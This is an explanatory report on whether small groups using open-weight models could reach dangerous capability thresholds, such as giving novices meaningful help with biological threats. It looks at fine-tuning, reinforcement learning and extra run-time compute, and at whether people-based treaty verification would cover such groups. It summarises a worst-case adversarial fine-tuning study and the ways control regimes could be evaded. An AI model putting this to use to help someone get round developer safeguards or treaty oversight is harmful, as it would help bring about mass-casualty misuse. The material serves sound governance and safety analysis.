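# Reaching dangerous AI capabilities without pretraining: small groups, open-weight models and whom a treaty would have to cover

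## What are the routes to a dangerous capability, and why would a treaty count people?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set by training. Training a frontier model (one of the best in the world at the time) from scratch takes many thousands of specialised chips and hundreds of skilled staff, and only a few companies can assemble both.

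Proposals to restrain AI by treaty rely on that concentration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, contains a draft treaty. Under that draft, inspectors would track the chips and also the people who know how to build such systems.

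Some developers, however, publish their models' weights. A group that downloads a published model gets the results of expensive training without paying for it. The group can then train the model further on a chosen subject, or use more computing power each time the model runs. If these cheaper routes can produce a model that gives, for example, useful help with a biological weapon, then inspectors who monitor only the staff of the big companies are monitoring too few people.

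### One model, from pretraining to use

Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow from start to finish because its developer published the data, the code and the costs along with the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released it in late 2025. The larger version has 32 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026, but it went through the same training stages as much larger models.

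Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. This is how it learns general patterns of language, fact and computer code. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 5.5 trillion tokens in the main run and about 47 days for the whole stage, most of them on 1,024 H100s. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a standard unit, converting other hardware into "H100-equivalents".

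Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The usual estimate, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets it out, is

C = 6 × N × T

where N is the number of weights and T the number of training tokens. For Olmo 3 that gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips dominate the bill at this stage. The text is mostly there for the taking, though it needs heavy filtering, and the scarce people are those who can keep a thousand chips working in step for weeks.

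Post-training is any training that changes the weights after pretraining. It turns a model that only continues a text into one that answers questions and works through problems. One form is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Olmo 2, the previous generation, the developers used about 939,000 examples, which is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. In fine-tuning, the money goes on data, because somebody has to write, collect or check the examples.

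Distillation avoids that expense by training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a developer might have a large model write solutions to a hundred thousand physics problems, then fine-tune a small model on those solutions.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers, only a way of scoring attempts. The model makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, the model might try a maths problem sixteen times while a checker rewards the attempts that end in the right number. Most of the computing can go into producing the attempts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts this step at 68,500 chip-hours in the final runs for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, compared with about 1.05 million for pretraining.

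Post-training has grown relative to pretraining. *mSFT* (2026) estimates that it made up between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent of all training FLOP in the three sizes of Olmo 2. For Olmo 3, it took about nine of the 56 days of training. FLOP and days aren't directly comparable, but the increase is clear, and RL accounts for much of it.

After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued their best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced Olmo 3.1. At the $2 per chip-hour that *Olmo 3* assumes, the extra run would have cost about $226,000, compared with $2.75 million for the original 56 days. An outsider with the weights would be doing something similar, training a finished model further without doing any pretraining.

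This comparison understates what an outsider would need, because the developers already had working software and knew which run was their best. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, more than 91 per cent of the computing in Olmo 3's post-training stages went into development, which meant trying out data, scoring rules and settings, compared with 68.5 per cent for pretraining. A newcomer has to run those failed experiments too or hire someone who knows which ones to skip, and this is where skilled people are most valuable.

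Each answer from a trained model takes inference compute, the computing used to run the model. Users can get better answers by using more of it. They can let the model reason at greater length, or ask the same question 32 times and keep the most common answer. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, so a 10,000-token answer from Olmo 3 takes around 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and 32 of them take around 2 × 10¹⁶. Pretraining the model took as much compute as answering about fifty million questions 32 times each. A small group can therefore use far more inference compute than usual on the few questions it cares about.

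A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure without changing its weights. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which equips a language model with a code browser and a debugger and was the first such system to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Building a scaffold takes programmers' time and inference compute for testing, but once the method is public, it spreads freely.

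Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that gains of this kind cost little compared with pretraining, and that complex scaffolds can yield more as the underlying model improves. If they are right, publishing a stronger model also increases the gains available through these cheap routes.

All of this requires a base model, the model a group starts from, which its developer may have only pretrained or also post-trained. A small group will almost certainly use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Scher and colleagues list that model's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, several times that of Olmo 3, and anyone who downloads the model benefits from all of that training.

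OpenAI staff took this possibility seriously before the release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary who lacks the expertise and chips to build such a model from scratch, but has technical skill, good RL software and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. They then acted as this adversary, using OpenAI's training methods.

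### A threshold that stays where it is

How much such an adversary has to do depends on what counts as dangerous. A capability threshold is a fixed level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling hazardous models, sets a well-known one. It classifies a model as "High" in biology and chemistry if the model can give novices meaningful counterfactual assistance that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

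In that definition, a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the threshold concerns students and technicians, not experienced weapons scientists. "Counterfactual" means that help counts only if it goes beyond what the same person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The threshold covers help with known threats. Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat belongs to a higher level, "Critical", as does carrying out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. At both levels, OpenAI is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

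Someone with a dangerously capable model would still have to build a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* points out that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

When a company releases a model, it cannot directly observe how much the model would help novices beyond what they could do without it, so it uses tests as stand-ins. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released to approved laboratories on 30 October 2026. The model scored 85.0 per cent on a test of risky biological knowledge, above the indicative threshold of 80 per cent for High. OpenAI had counted every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training can hide what a model knows. The model passed the threshold on three of four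 such tests, but OpenAI cautions that they measure specific abilities and do not fully assess the capacity to do harm, so they show only approximately whether a model has reached High.

OpenAI can also redraw the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite of the framework was under way. Unlike the frontier, though, the threshold does not move merely because somebody builds a better model. Staying at the frontier means matching the leaders' spending year after year. To reach a fixed threshold, a latecomer only has to get as far as the leaders once got, and can use everything that people have learned or published since. OpenAI's choice of 2021 as the baseline also helps keep the threshold fixed. If the company measured against current tools instead, the bar for "counterfactual" help would rise as good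 free models spread.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, as algorithms and data improve. On that trend, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at first would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later. The estimate is a historical average and concerns training a model from scratch. A group that starts from the best available open-weight model needs even less compute, only enough to close the gap between that model and the threshold. The gap narrows every time a developer releases a stronger open-weight model, even if the group does nothing.

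### Why inspectors would turn to people

The draft treaty would limit chips and large training runs, and ban research that would make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. The research ban is included because the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold each year. If research continued unrestricted, ever smaller clusters could achieve the same result, until the clusters needed were too small for the chip limits to cover.

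Research is hard to see from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Testing whether an idea holds at large scale takes more chips and is easier to detect, but during the early work an inspector has little to track except the researchers.

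This is the reason for people-based verification, which checks compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and protecting whistleblowers. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work close to them, and the researcher's home state could oversee the interview. Inspectors would monitor where these people work, so they could investigate when a specialist leaves a known job and doesn't appear in a new one. Auditors would be permanently based in organisations whose permitted work is hard to distinguish from forbidden work. Anyone who reported a violation would have an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and, if needed, asylum for themselves and their family.

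Most of this has precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a facility's staff, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. None of it requires new hardware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as feasible within a year.

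The method assumes that few people can do the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, few enough for inspectors to know a good share. Scher adds the condition that humans, rather than AI systems, remain the main drivers of the research.

A less obvious assumption is that each project is large. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also propose interviews and whistleblower programmes, but for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they rely on the large workforce such projects employ. They say the main weakness of whistleblowing is that its success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

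There is little historical evidence about small conspiracies. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that at least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers in their sample were insiders, and estimated that the median organisation had about 38,000 employees. They drew the sample from lists of famous cases, which may favour large institutions. Even so, a group of five friends contains at most five potential informants and has no personnel department for an inspector to question.

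People-based verification therefore works best when the world has few capable researchers and each project is large. The covered population, the people whose work verifiers would have to know about for the method to succeed, is then small enough that someone could keep a list of its members.

However, the skill Scher describes as rare is the ability to advance the frontier. That may be the right skill to count for the draft treaty's own purpose, since superintelligence would be more advanced than anything that exists. Scher therefore expects rogue academics and poorly funded researchers to make progress slowly or through some new paradigm, if at all. But a group that wants a fixed, lower level of dangerous capability does not need to advance the frontier, because it can apply published methods to a published model.

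Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft agreement, recognize part of the difficulty. They warn that innovations that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would pose a major risk to the agreement and its verification.

Wallace and colleagues also note that building some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so not just anyone could be the adversary they imagined. A few hundred people could lead a frontier project, millions can download a model, and many people's skills fall somewhere between. If a group can skip pretraining, the treaty's premise that few people can do what it forbids depends on how many of those in between could do the work.

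## How much can fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add to a finished base model?

A group that skips pretraining starts with a base model that another developer built, and further training is the most direct way to close the gap between that model and the capability threshold. Researchers agree that further training improves a model at the subjects it is trained on, but they disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base could already do. This disagreement matters a good deal to a group that cannot build a better base.

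### Training on examples

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, but on far less text. Each example pairs a prompt with a good answer. The software looks up the probability the model gives to each token of the good answer and computes a loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one at 0.9 adds only about 0.1. The software then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After a few passes through the examples, the model produces answers similar to the ones in them.

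Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, because the chips have to hold the weights, a direction of change for each one and usually a running record of earlier changes. Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, avoid most of this. A model's weights sit in large matrices, and a typical one might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. The group freezes this matrix, W, and trains two thin ones beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then runs with

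W + B × A

The product B × A is as large as W, but it comes from only 131,072 adjustable numbers, less than 1 per cent of the number in W. This mostly saves memory, since the chips still have to run the whole model on every example. The method also limits the group to a simpler change to each matrix, which is often enough to specialise a model in a subject but may be too little for it to absorb a very large body of new material.

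Distillation uses the same procedure, but a stronger model writes the answers. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe Orca, a model with 13 billion weights. Its developers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a large, varied set of complex questions and explain the answers in detail, then fine-tuned Orca to imitate them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 2.5 per cent as much computing as pretraining the model. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, which they think took about ten times as much computing to train.

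Distillation cannot improve the best existing model, because it needs a better one to copy. This limits a small group less, since someone else has already built a stronger model. But the group needs that model's answers on the subject it cares about, and if the subject is dangerous, the developer may have trained the model to refuse.

### Training on scored attempts

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, so it can in principle go further than copying them. The dominant version in work on reasoning is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores each attempt.

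A raw score doesn't tell the software how strongly to adjust the weights. A correct answer to a problem the model always solves should change little, whereas a correct answer to a problem it nearly always fails is worth reinforcing. A widely used solution is to make several attempts at the same problem and compare each with the others. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula for this group-relative advantage:

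advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right. The right ones score 1 and the wrong ones 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the six wrong ones. It reinforces rarer successes more strongly. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65.

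If all eight attempts fail, every score is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then 0 ÷ ε, which is 0, so the problem contributes nothing to the update and the computation used for those attempts is wasted. The same happens when all eight succeed. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend discards both kinds of group.

How often this happens depends on the model's starting ability. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, less than 1 per cent of groups of eight contain a success, and the rest are useless. If the model never solves the problem, adding more groups doesn't help. According to *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), training can reinforce a correct line of reasoning only if the model produces it during exploration. Developers can soften this limit by starting with easier problems, giving partial credit, or fine-tuning on worked solutions until the model sometimes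 succeeds. These methods take extra work and some knowledge of the subject.

The need for a checker also affects which dangerous capabilities this route suits. A program can test in seconds whether code does what it should, but not whether advice would help a novice in a laboratory. To train a model to give such advice, a group would have to use a stand-in such as exam questions and hope that the skill carried over.

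### Measuring the gain in units of pretraining

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare. Ten points on a maths exam and ten points on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain: how much more pretraining would have produced the same result. If a model trained with computing C reaches a certain score after fine-tuning, and an unmodified model of the same family would need computing C′ to reach it, then

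compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

For example, suppose a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 40 per cent on a test, and fine-tuning raises its score to 55 per cent. If a model without fine-tuning would need 5 × 10²³ FLOP to score 55 per cent, the gain from fine-tuning is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute.

Davidson and colleagues ran no new experiments but searched published results from the era of GPT-3 and GPT-4 for cases in which a small modified model had beaten a larger unmodified one. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. They did not count the cost of labour.

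| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 maths solutions | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on the harder maths tests | about 10% | unchanged |
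| Orca: distillation from stronger models | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning and RL on human preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

The largest numbers in the table are the least reliable. InstructGPT's 3,900 comes from human ratings of the same quality its developers trained it to maximise. A large gain can also mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on that test, so almost any other method looks good against it. And researchers tend to publish comparisons that favour their technique.

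*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies improvements to pretraining, treats the gain as varying with the amount of computing used rather than as a fixed multiplier, because some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A gain of 20 on a model from 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what the same technique would add to a model in 2026, especially as developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release.

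A newer estimate concerns reasoning training, which uses RL and fine-tuning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with GPT-4o, the model it probably came from. Epoch AI fitted a curve of test score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute would have given o1's score. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Other pairs of models and other tests gave multiples from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than their predecessors.

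Only part of that gain comes from training, because reasoning models also write far longer answers. Epoch AI roughly separated the two effects by comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude, the newer of which could run with or without extended thinking. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which would make each equivalent to about a threefold increase in pretraining. This may still overstate the effect of training, because even with extended thinking switched off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Epoch AI also assumed that the newer version was the older one plus reasoning training.

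A threefold gain is about equal to one year of the fall in training costs that Scher and colleagues cite, and a tenfold gain to about two years. That could be enough for a group whose base model is a year or two short of the threshold, but a group much further behind would need a gain well above average on its particular subject.

### Gains in one subject and gains across many

Training aimed at one subject can improve a model more in that subject than general training does, so a narrow gain may be larger than average. Davidson and colleagues note that a model trained to use a calculator improves only on tasks that involve arithmetic. But they also expect similar techniques to work in other domains, so a method developed for maths may be a starting point for other subjects.

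The estimates for specialised data need care. Goemans and colleagues cite the review by Davidson and colleagues as showing that such data can match a thousandfold increase in pretraining. Apart from the InstructGPT figure, the review contains an estimate that Minerva's fine-tuning was equivalent to a 1,700-fold increase on a hard maths test. That number comes from extending a fitted line, and Davidson and colleagues say that some of their estimates made this way seem implausibly high. The direct comparison, in which the fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights beat a plain one with 540 billion, supports a gain of at least 67-fold, and part of that may be due to the larger model's inefficient training.

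Reasoning training has broader effects. Epoch AI found that it made essentially no difference on only about 10 per cent of the tests it examined, and raised scores by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken barely improved. The largest gains were in maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. Standard tests favour questions with checkable answers, so the average across tests probably overstates how much reasoning training helps with ordinary work.

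A gain in one subject can also come with a loss in another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (14 billion weights) and Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion), on the same 48,000 maths problems. The run lasted 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. Both models improved at maths, but on many tests in other subjects one model got better while the other got worse.

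Fine-tuning did more damage than RL. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on 40,000 worked maths solutions, Gemma got worse at every kind of task outside maths. Qwen got worse in most areas but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. A larger Qwen model had written the solutions, so they suited Qwen better. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that RL strengthens any approach that already works for the model, whereas fine-tuning strengthens only the approaches in the examples.

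A company that sells a general assistant has to keep it good at most things, but a group that wants one dangerous capability may not mind if its model gets worse at unrelated tasks, such as summarising novels. The model still needs the general skills that a novice would rely on, such as understanding a badly worded question or working out what went wrong. It can lose those skills and still score well on a narrow test.

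### Does reinforcement learning create ability or draw it out?

If RL can only strengthen what a model already does now and then, the base model sets a ceiling on what a small group can achieve. To look for that ceiling, researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

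1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is. Pass@k at a large k comes closer to measuring everything within its reach.

The best-known comparison of base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL) is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the RL-trained models did better when allowed a few attempts, but the base models matched or beat them when allowed many. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mainly sharpens reasoning patterns the base model already prefers.

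Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in a thousand. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of two kinds of problem, and the base model solves the first kind 30 per cent of the time and the second kind 1 per cent of the time. Training raises success on the first kind to 90 per cent, but it also strengthens habits that are wrong for the second kind, where success falls to 1 in 10,000. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solves nearly every problem, while the trained model solves all of the first kind but only about a tenth of the second, or 55 per cent overall.

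In reply, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that prolonged RL broadened the range of problems a model could solve. According to Cheng and colleagues, substantial gains of this kind tend to appear on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds at first. On this view, earlier experiments stopped too soon or used problems that the base model could already solve given enough attempts.

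Pass@k is also an imperfect measure, because a thousand attempts leave a lot of room for lucky guesses, particularly when the answer is a single number. Cheng and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2026), who found that the comparison can change when graders check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Experiments published in 2026 support parts of both positions. Cheng and colleagues compared their models at 1,024 attempts per problem. The most common result, especially in maths, matched Yue and colleagues' finding that training improved performance on one attempt but worsened it on 1,024. But on BoxNet, a planning task at which the base models rarely succeeded, maths training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a competitive programming test.

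They also read the solutions. On 240 questions with 16 attempts each, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is limited evidence of new ability, because an approach that the base model takes once in a hundred attempts would usually be missing from a sample of 16. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL could widen coverage just by making rare approaches common. If training raises a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent, even if the model has learned no new approach.

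*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. What the paper calls a non-trivial fraction of them became solvable during RL, both on a test that resembled the training data and on one that did not. Training only on problems that had gone unsolved in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training on easier problems could lower it. The paper treats this as proof that RL expands what a model can do. But a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

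Chess allows a closer look because researchers can calculate the probability that a model assigns to every legal move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports experiments on small models, with 5 million to 1 billion weights, pretrained on human games and then trained with RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that the model already favoured. In the larger models, pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 hardly changed. Using the same compute for more pretraining was often better for pass@16.

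Some of the lost coverage may be avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method that keeps the model close to its base on selected problems. It reports that the method stops RL from destroying solutions the base model could already find, but does not claim that it discovers new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) comes closer to the view of Yue and colleagues. It examines models' internal representations of arithmetic errors and concludes that RL changed which answers the models gave without reshaping those representations. However, arithmetic is a small part of reasoning, and a model could make better use of the same representations.

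*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an account in which the two positions are closer than they sound. A model completes a long task only if it gets every step right, so its chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task about 1 per cent of the time. If training raises the rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the whole task about 36 per cent of the time. At 50 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 13. The model had every individual skill before this training, but in practice it can now complete a task that it could not complete before.

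For a small group, then, whether the ability is "new" matters less than how low the base model's success rate can be before RL stops working. If Yue and colleagues are broadly right, the group should choose the strongest base model it can find and expect training to make it more reliable. Evaluators could estimate the limit of what training can achieve before release by sampling the base model many times. If the ProRL position is right, a group that trains for long enough could produce abilities that no evaluator saw in the base model, and tests before release would understate the risk.

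Even if training only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, that can matter a great deal when nobody can check the answers. A group that can test code automatically may be content with one success in a thousand, because it can generate a thousand attempts and keep the one that works. A novice who receives a thousand sets of instructions, 999 of them wrong, can't tell which one is right. The novice therefore gains the most from reliability, but RL is also hardest to apply when answers can't be checked. A group in that position would have to fine-tune the model on expert examples or use RL on an imperfect substitute for the real task.

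### How quickly the returns run out

Khatri and colleagues measured how performance grows as a developer puts more computing into RL. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, mostly on maths problems with a model of 8 billion weights. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

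R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after RL training with an amount of computing C, and R₀ is the share before training. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as computing increases. C_mid is the amount of computing that delivers half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run that uses a tenth of C_mid gets about 9 per cent of the possible gain, and one that uses ten times C_mid gets about 91 per cent. Any further computing can add only the remaining 9 per cent or so.

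The curve lets a developer predict the results of a long run from a shorter one. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the next 50,000 closely followed the prediction. They also found that different recipes have different ceilings. For instance, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones, and certain settings made training unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

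An inexperienced group could easily waste its budget on such details. But Khatri and colleagues published their recipe, so other groups can use it without repeating the 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments behind it.

Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their own runs, then checked their forecasts by training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing. The forecasts held up well for maths and for average scores but were less reliable for coding and planning, which the training had covered little or not at all. A group that trains on a substitute task would therefore have trouble predicting how much the real capability will improve.

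A better starting model can greatly reduce the amount of RL needed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with later work, reports that a much larger model in Khatri and colleagues' experiments outperformed a smaller one with a sixth of the RL computing. In the chess study, models that better predicted human games after pretraining also played better after a given amount of RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion weights that trained on maths. All of these models are tiny beside current open-weight ones, but if the pattern holds at larger sizes, every stronger open release lets a small group achieve more with the same amount of RL.

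The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that reinforcement learning (RL) gives poor returns at the frontier. Using OpenAI's published results, he estimates that a developer needs about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Companies could make large increases at first because they started with very little RL compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. A tenfold increase would bring RL to 37.5 per cent of pretraining compute, and a 10,000-fold increase would bring it to 375 times pretraining compute.

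Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, accepts much of this but objects that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. The second objection matters more for a small group than for a frontier company, because a group that needs only a fixed level of capability can wait for the cost to fall.

Frontier RL is becoming expensive. Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between two generations of xAI's Grok. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis which concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. As RL takes up more of the total expense of a frontier model, a group that can afford only RL can no longer assume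 that it is avoiding most of that expense.

A modest budget can still pay for one substantial run. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed for Olmo 3, a million dollars buys about 500,000 GPU-hours, five times what R1-Zero's RL took. If development took the same share of the budget as in Olmo 3's post-training, the final run would get about 45,000 GPU-hours. That is less than half of what R1-Zero's RL took, but well above the 16,000 that Khatri and colleagues used for most of their larger comparisons. But two more tenfold increases would bring the final run alone to several million GPU-hours, more than such a group could pay for.

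Whether the group needs such a run depends on how much further training its base model's developer has already done. Before Meta released Llama 4, the essay *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* warned that an open-weight model might look harmless at release, then become far more capable once outsiders learned to add reasoning training. Developers now often add that training themselves. The group then starts with a more capable model, but further general improvement takes more training. The gains that still take little training are likely to be in subjects the developer left out, and a developer worried about misuse has good reason to leave out the dangerous ones.

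## How far can extra computing at run time replace training?

A group that has a model's weights but can't afford a long training run can spend its money on running the model instead. It can let the model reason at greater length, have it make many attempts and choose among them, or build a scaffold that splits a task into smaller pieces. None of these methods changes the weights, so the group needs no training data and no large cluster of linked chips. If these methods can do much of what training does, the group could close part of the remaining gap between the best open-weight model and the capability threshold by paying for more tokens.

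Goemans and colleagues use "inference gain" for any improvement in capability that comes from using more computing when a model runs. They use "systems gain" for improvements that come from what people add to a finished model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or several copies working together. They also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a systems gain, although it changes the weights. In practice the two gains overlap, because a scaffold that calls a model fifty times uses about fifty times as much computing as a single call.

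### Longer reasoning

A language model does roughly the same amount of computing for every token it writes, so a model that must answer at once can do very little computing to find the answer. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each step becomes input for the next. The model can then break the problem into parts, catch mistakes and change its approach.

Ord's estimate that RL gives poor returns comes from a chart OpenAI published with o1 in 2024, showing scores on AIME, a difficult maths competition. By Epoch AI's reading, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to about 80 per cent, whereas 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33 to about 66 per cent. These readings are rough because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis and plotted few points.

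Models before o1 gained much less from extra reasoning. Goemans and colleagues credit RL with the change, so longer reasoning can't fully replace training, because someone has to train the model to reason first. The developers of many open-weight models have already done this. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, have low, medium and high reasoning settings, and switching between them takes no expertise.

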